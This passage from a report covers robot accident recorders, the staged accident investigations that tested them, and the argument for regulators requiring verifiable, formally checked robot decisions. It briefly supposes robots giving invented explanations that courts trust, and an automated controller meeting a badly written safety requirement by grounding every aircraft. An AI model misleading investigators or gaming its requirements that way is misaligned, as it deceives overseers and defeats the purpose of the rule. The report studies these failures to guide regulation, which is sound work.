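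A third difficulty concerns Winfield and colleagues' suggestion that the log could help a robot answer its user's "why" questions. They admit in a footnote that the robot's controller would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the rule that the recorder is passive. Without that rule, a faulty log could change the robot's behaviour, and investigators would have to treat the recorder as a possible cause of the accident. The draft does not propose it, but a separate program could read a copy of the log and speak to the user without sending anything to the controller.

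### The staged accidents

RoboTIPS tested its recorders by staging accidents and having people investigate them. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, because crash-test dummies and simulated humans cannot give testimony. The investigators, who did not know the script, inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the robot's log, then tried to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

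In the first scenario, an elderly person living alone has collapsed, and the care robot that should have called for help is wandering aimlessly. *Robot Accident Investigation* had already worked through a hypothetical version of this accident. In that version, the log shows that the robot repeatedly lost its connection to the home's central hub, but it has no entry for the fall. A cleaner mentions that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant, which explains its damaged sensors. The investigators need both the log and the cleaner's account to conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm.

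The team staged the scenario at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a pilot in April 2022 and a full event that July. Winfield reports that in the pilot, two investigators from Oxford correctly deduced the robot's role from the log and some "not always reliable" testimony. He withheld the details to avoid spoiling the repeat. According to RoboTIPS (2025), a collection of the project's own news reports, the two specialists who investigated the July accident also reached the right answer.

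The second case, in Oxford in June 2023, concerned a girl whose attachment to a robotic dog had become addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons the team staged only the investigation, not the harm to the child. The investigators used testimony and the log to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

The third test, in February 2024, has the fullest published account. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, used a powered suit for the arms made by a company called Tribonix. Its recorder logged 12 values once a second:

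- four readings of electrical activity in the wearer's muscles, from the biceps and triceps of each arm;
- two decision signals, which activate the left and right elbow motors;
- the position, torque and temperature of each elbow, six values in all.

In the story, Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the suit, scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the suit's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and goes back to lifting boxes without waiting for a replacement supervisor. A box falls on his face, and he cannot raise his hands to protect himself because the suit has stopped responding.

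The investigators realised that they had two accidents to explain. For the scuffle, the log showed no movement of the suit's arms, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But they had low confidence in this finding because an unplanned fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. The recorder also took readings only once a second, so it might have missed a quick shove.

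They were highly confident about Paul's own accident. Every value in the log had dropped to zero, which they took as evidence that the suit had lost power. They were right, because the team had deliberately disconnected it. However, a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, a problem that emerged in the debriefing. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working.

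The investigators recommended that co-workers keep a minimum safe distance from the wearer, that a senior manager's instruction to stop or to wait for a supervisor be mandatory, that the suit be designed so that a power failure cannot freeze it under load, and that an alarm sound if the muscle sensors fail. The first two recommendations concern the workplace, and investigators could probably have made them from the interviews alone. The unplanned fault led to the last one.

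The investigators also found the log hard to read. They had no exoskeleton specialist on the team and wanted a tool for plotting or replaying the data. They thought they should have studied the log before the interviews to ask better questions, but they also saw a risk in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

These tests show that people can use such a log in a realistic investigation, but not how much it helps, because the published accounts describe no comparison in which another team investigated the same accident without a recorder. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run, since the actors could repeat their testimony to a second pair of investigators. The tests were also not fully independent, because the researchers who built the recorder also wrote the accident scenarios, and Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation,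 had co-written *Robot Accident Investigation*. Pepper followed a predefined behaviour in the full event, so that test provides little evidence about robots whose behaviour comes from machine learning.

### Privacy and control of the data

A useful recorder also monitors the people around the robot. *Robot Accident Investigation* proposes that the Pepper robot's recorder should keep camera images, sound from the microphones and a record of what people say to the robot. Pattinson and colleagues found that 95% of respondents thought self-driving cars should record data that insurers could use to investigate accidents, but 79% opposed recording conversations in the car and 56% opposed video of the interior. People would presumably object at least as strongly to being recorded by a robot in their bedroom.

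Winfield and Winkle's solution for the teddy bear, a short log kept on the robot, reduces the problem. It also avoids the kind of objection that the Scottish Faculty of Advocates raised about automated cars. According to MLex's *UK report on automated cars spotlights major data-protection questions ahead*, the advocates had "severe doubts" that keeping data for years could be proportionate. But short logs suit sudden accidents better than slow ones. A child's unhealthy attachment to a robotic dog may take weeks to develop, and a recorder that holds only the last few hours would miss most of it. A sparse long-term record without sound or images might be a reasonable compromise.

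The draft standard does not address who controls the data. Investigators of accidents involving automated cars have had to ask manufacturers for data from proprietary loggers, and a manufacturer may be a party to the dispute. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that companies testing self-driving cars on public roads owe the public their data, because they expose people to risk while developing private intellectual property. This argument is weaker for a robot that someone has bought for her own home, where the data are mostly about her. She has a better claim to the log than the public or the manufacturer, though an injured visitor would also have a claim.

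An open format would let outsiders read a log without the manufacturer's software, but they would still need the manufacturer to tell them what decision 0020 meant. The draft could fix this by requiring the list of codes to be stored with the log.

### Learned systems and robots as witnesses

A recorder can store a robot's decision without explaining it. If a neural network decides that a robot should turn left, the log can hold the camera image and the command, but there may be no readable reason for the choice. An investigator could try feeding the same inputs into the same network to see when its choice changes. That requires complete inputs and the exact version of the software. The draft suggests recording one image every ten seconds and makes even the robot's version number optional.

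Robots can increasingly give their own fluent accounts of events. *On robots with reasoning capabilities and human-like appearance and behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, including Winfield and Jirotka, 2025) examines what would happen if investigators or courts relied on these accounts. A robot cannot legally testify because it is not a person, but a court might accept its account as evidence. A judge unfamiliar with AI may trust even an invented explanation too readily, and challenging it takes expert help that a poor defendant may be unable to afford.

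Salvini and colleagues recommend that investigators should always be able to extract the raw data, and should treat the robot's account as one piece of evidence among several. This makes a passive recorder more useful, because investigators can check the robot's account against its data. Human testimony about robots needs checking too. Accident investigators interviewed by the researchers said that witnesses describe social robots as they would people or animals, for example as shy. By contrast, they said, nobody expects a flight crew to call the flight control system "a bit aggressive".

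If a robot can do harm by what it says, its conversations need to be recorded. The 2022 draft has fields for a user's commands and the robot's replies, which would show whether RoboTED, the imaginary teddy bear, had told a child that it loved her. But RoboTED's chatbot runs on remote servers. A recorder inside the bear could store the whole conversation but not the instructions and software that produced the replies, so investigators would also need a log from the company that runs the servers.

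## The case for regulators to demand verifiable decisions

Several members of Verifiable Autonomy argue that regulators should ask for evidence of why an autonomous system makes its decisions, as well as of how it performs. In 2013, a year before the project began, Fisher, Dennis and Webster wrote in *Verifying autonomous systems* that methods for certifying such systems were urgently needed. Fisher, Dennis, Winfield and six co-authors set out much of the argument in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, and Fisher developed it in later papers and talks.

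### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Society licenses people and certifies machines that are in a position to do harm, from surgeons to chainsaws.
2. An autonomous system takes over decisions that a licensed person used to make. An autopilot can already hold a course, but a human pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency.
3. Judging such decisions properly requires knowing the reasons for them.
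4. Engineers can build systems whose reasons an inspector can examine, which nobody can do with a human pilot.
5. Regulators should therefore require evidence about a system's reasons as well as its performance.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) supports it with the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. The car may have a false belief about the limit, or it may believe that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. A speed camera would record the same offence in both cases, but only the car with the false belief about the limit has a fault that is likely to recur on the same road.

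Driving examiners can judge candidates by watching them drive, without inspecting their reasons, because they can take a great deal for granted about a human. Fisher and colleagues point out that no rule tells pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, since any pilot would notice losing one. Software detects only what its designers have provided for. It could also pass a written exam using stored answers without being able to apply them. Software therefore needs a wider examination than a person does. Inspecting its reasons is attractive because no examiner could stage every situation in which common sense might matter.

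The members have proved properties of some agents' decisions, but they do not propose a law requiring a proof for every robot. They ask regulators to cover high-level decisions as well as physical operation, to state requirements precisely, and to insist on ethical rules that an inspector can read. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* also calls for a mandatory standard recorder in driverless cars. Fisher comes closest to demanding proof in the closing slides of *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (2019), which suggest that "perhaps" we should never fully rely on a component that nobody has formally verified.

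### How to check an agent's decisions

The case depends technically on having a rational agent make the high-level choices and separate feedback control software carry them out, for example by steering or keeping an aircraft level. Fisher would formally verify the agent and use simulation, testing or monitoring for the control software, with practical tests for the whole machine.

Fisher and Dennis usually check the agent's actual program rather than a simplified model of it. Their tool runs the program, and wherever execution could continue in more than one way, it follows one branch, then backs up and follows the others. A second component checks every run for a breach of the requirement. Checking the program itself avoids the risk that a model differs from it, but it can be slow.

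*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) revisits. An uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its ethical policy ranks four principles, with the worst to break first: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. A planning system proposes landing sites and labels each with the principles that landing there would break.

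| Landing site | Principle broken | When the policy permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Whenever it is available |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property | Only if there is no empty field |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property | Only if there is no empty field |
| Field containing people | Do not harm people | Only if there is nowhere else |

The four landing sites can be available in 15 combinations, not counting the case with nowhere to land. Eight include an empty field, which the aircraft must choose. In six others, it must choose the road or the power lines. In the last, only the field of people is available. The model checker went through the combinations and confirmed that the agent chose as the policy required.

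Let *v(p)* be the severity of the worst principle that plan *p* breaks: 0 for none, 1 for property, 2 for the aircraft itself, 3 for animals and 4 for people. The general property is that if the agent chooses plan *c*, then *v(c)* ≤ *v(q)* for every available plan *q*. The full policy also considers how many principles a plan breaks. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, includes the important qualification that the agent never carries out a plan that it *knows* is unethical if it has an ethical one.

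The agent relies entirely on the planner's labels. If someone is asleep in the long grass and the planner labels the field empty, the aircraft lands on that person and the theorem is still true. The proof also does not guarantee that the planner has found every site, that the control software can get the aircraft to the chosen one, or that the ranking is right. The policy treats the road and the power lines as equally bad, but a pilot who knew that the lines supplied a hospital would not.

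The proof's scope is also limited because, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the agent reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances. Its designers assumed that other testing or verification had already ensured that its normal behaviour was ethical. As Fisher put it in 2015, verifying the agent shows "not what system does, but what it tries to do", and why.

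### Proposals for regulators

An inspector can compare a robot's ethical rules with a standard only if the robot stores them in a readable form. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a hypothetical "Ethics Markup Language", a standard format for files containing a robot's ethical rules, which the regulator could open but hackers could not alter. In 2017, there were no standards to compare such a file with. Even with standards, the inspector would still need evidence that the robot's decisions follow the rules in the file. Model checking could provide that evidence where an agent program uses the rules directly.

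The same paper proposes that regulators set requirements without prescribing how to verify them. A manufacturer could support its claim to meet a requirement with proof, simulation, testing or a mixture, provided it made clear how far the checking went. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, is an established way to present mixed evidence. The University of York has published a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex environments. A proof about an agent could be one piece of evidence in such a case, alongside test results for its cameras and brakes.

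Certification usually happens before a system enters service, but the system and its surroundings then change. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, therefore propose that the system check whether it is still operating within the limits the regulator certified. Despite the name, the system cannot issue itself a new certificate. It holds a "safety model" of its certified limits and a "self model" of how its parts should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the agent can tell the operator, rely on other sensors or change the mission. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is harder to catch. The proposal also depends on the agent's own monitoring being sound. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, raise the same problem for a more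 ambitious system that would update its own verification, because someone would have to verify the component that performs the updates.

The broadest proposal is the 2020 certification framework, which credits its funding to other grants rather than Verifiable Autonomy. It divides a system into three layers. The reactions layer does what an autopilot does, the rules layer follows regulations such as the rules of the air, and the principles layer handles situations the rules did not anticipate, including those where a rule should be broken. For instance, an aircraft about to crash should cross a forbidden boundary into an unpopulated area rather than stay within the boundary and come down on a town.

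To find out what to require at each layer, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues start from the way society licenses people for the same job. They ask:

- what the licence tests, and how to test software for the same ability;
- what the examiner assumes about any human candidate, such as common sense or a wish to survive;
- which laws apply, and when breaking them is justified;
- what the controls assume about their user, such as hands or human reaction times.

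They also want regulators to specify how much work the system must do. Otherwise, an automated air traffic controller could meet a badly written safety requirement by grounding every aircraft, since this would prevent every collision. This method is practical for pilots and drivers, who need licences, but it offers less for a companion robot because people don't need a licence to provide companionship.

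### Parliament and the nuclear regulator

The project's members have put their case to public bodies, but the documented results are modest. Winfield's 2016 evidence to a parliamentary committee, for example, mentioned the project. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* notes that the Commons Science and Technology Committee's 2016 report on robotics and AI raised concerns about transparent decision-making and accountability, but this does not show that the project prompted those concerns.

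The link with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees safety at British nuclear sites, is much firmer. Fisher, Dennis and their colleague Matt Luckcuck worked with it through a later research programme, Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN), as they describe in an article for Policy@Manchester (2022). This work led to RAIN's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments with sections on formal methods and ethical impact. Three of its authors worked for the regulator. In *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck (2022) describes the white paper as a basis for further consultation, so it is guidance and not a rule.

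ONR, the nuclear regulator, describes the British regime as goal-setting and non-prescriptive, so operators can choose how to meet its goals. A site operator may use AI if it can adequately justify the AI's safety and security. That justification could include a formal proof but does not have to.

### Objections and replies

Robots contain more and more learned software, which is hard to verify. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher (2021) responds that designers should use machine learning to recognise patterns and adapt, and leave the decisions to rational agents. He criticises the popular alternative, which is to let a system act freely and have a monitor flag anything bad. His approach works for robots built this way, but it does not help a regulator faced with a robot whose neural network turns camera images directly into movements. Requiring verifiable reasons from that robot would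 in effect require a different design, which is hard to reconcile with leaving manufacturers free to choose their methods.

Requiring verifiable decisions could bar a learned system that has a better accident record than its verifiable rival. The requirement makes most sense where failures are rare but catastrophic, because a reliable accident record then takes too long to collect. Fisher, Collins and colleagues cite an aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which nobody could confirm by test flights alone. A regulator would probably learn more about a robot vacuum cleaner from a few years of ordinary use than from a proof.

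Researchers are extending formal methods beyond agents like the one in the aircraft. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. It reports that Priya and Rao applied automated theorem proving to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, and that Ghosh and Smith model-checked an uncrewed aircraft's choices in changing surroundings. All these methods require someone to express the ethical property in logic.

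Another difficulty is that the model may not match the world. Fisher says that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. His group partly avoids the problem by stating properties in terms of what the robot believes. In one case study of a care robot, the property was that the robot will always try to wake the human when it believes there is a fire. Checking this requires no model of fire, but a robot whose broken smoke sensor missed a real fire would still satisfy the property. Fisher's remedy is to combine proof with simulation and physical tests, so that each can expose errors in the others. Monitoring in service also helps, but it has limits. Leahy and colleagues observe that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid busy roads or stop.

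Someone also has to choose the ethical requirements. On one slide, Fisher asks where requirements come from and answers, "They don't!" A government can settle some of them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* cites a German plan to tell car designers that damage to property is always preferable to injury, and that cars must not classify people by age or size. Other requirements could come from designers or users. Even when everyone agrees on the values, a formal version of them may produce results nobody wanted.

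Dennis and Fisher found this out with a smart home they had programmed to follow the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to see their way out. Evacuating with the lights on had a total value of +9, but the small harm of switching on the lights was the means of saving everyone, so the principle forbade it and the house did not evacuate them.

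The two researchers argue that stakeholders could easily have approved this design because each part of it looked reasonable. They therefore recommend checking both that the program follows its ethical theory and that it does the right thing in specific scenarios, such as any fire by day or night. The second check is a sound safeguard against known dangers, but a person still has to think of the scenarios.

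The members largely concede the remaining objection, that nobody can fully prove a complex system correct. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* calls complete proof "unrealistic" and defends proofs about core parts as some evidence among other kinds. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues report that railway engineers already limit formal verification to the most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking, because of its cost. Better proving tools would reduce the cost, but they would not supply an accurate model of a living room. Regulators also need to remember that a certified system is legally "safe enough", not guaranteed safe, as Fisher, Collins and colleagues stress. A certificate that mentions a mathematical proof could easily lead buyers to think safety is guaranteed.

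### What current law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and Machinery Regulation of 2023, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, require or allow for records and call for evidence of safety, but none requires a formal proof of a system's decisions.

| Law | Records | Safety evidence | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events throughout the system's life | Risk management, technical documentation, and testing against measures set in advance | Not required |
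| Machinery Regulation | For autonomous machinery with self-evolving behaviour, data on safety-related decision-making, kept for a year | Risk assessment and technical documentation; outside assessment of safety components that learn | Not required |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Ministers can require companies to collect and share data | The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally | Not required |

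The Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for systems in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. The British government said in June 2025 that it planned to implement the full Automated Vehicles Act from the second half of 2027.

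The British law is furthest from the members' argument. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a performance standard. A company could presumably meet it with a learned system whose reasons for its decisions nobody can inspect, if the system drove well enough. But the Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame, and a log of the vehicle's decisions would help them.

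Technical standards go a little further than these laws. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, recommends formal methods for all but the lowest of its safety levels, according to Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues. But manufacturers do not have to follow the recommendation, and the standard was not written with autonomous decisions in mind.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to making manufacturers explain a machine's decisions, because it requires data on the decision-making process itself. The data serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the Regulation's safety requirements. If a self-learning robot arm struck a worker, the authority could ask what the arm's safety software had decided, but the manufacturer would not have to prove that the software would decide correctly next time.
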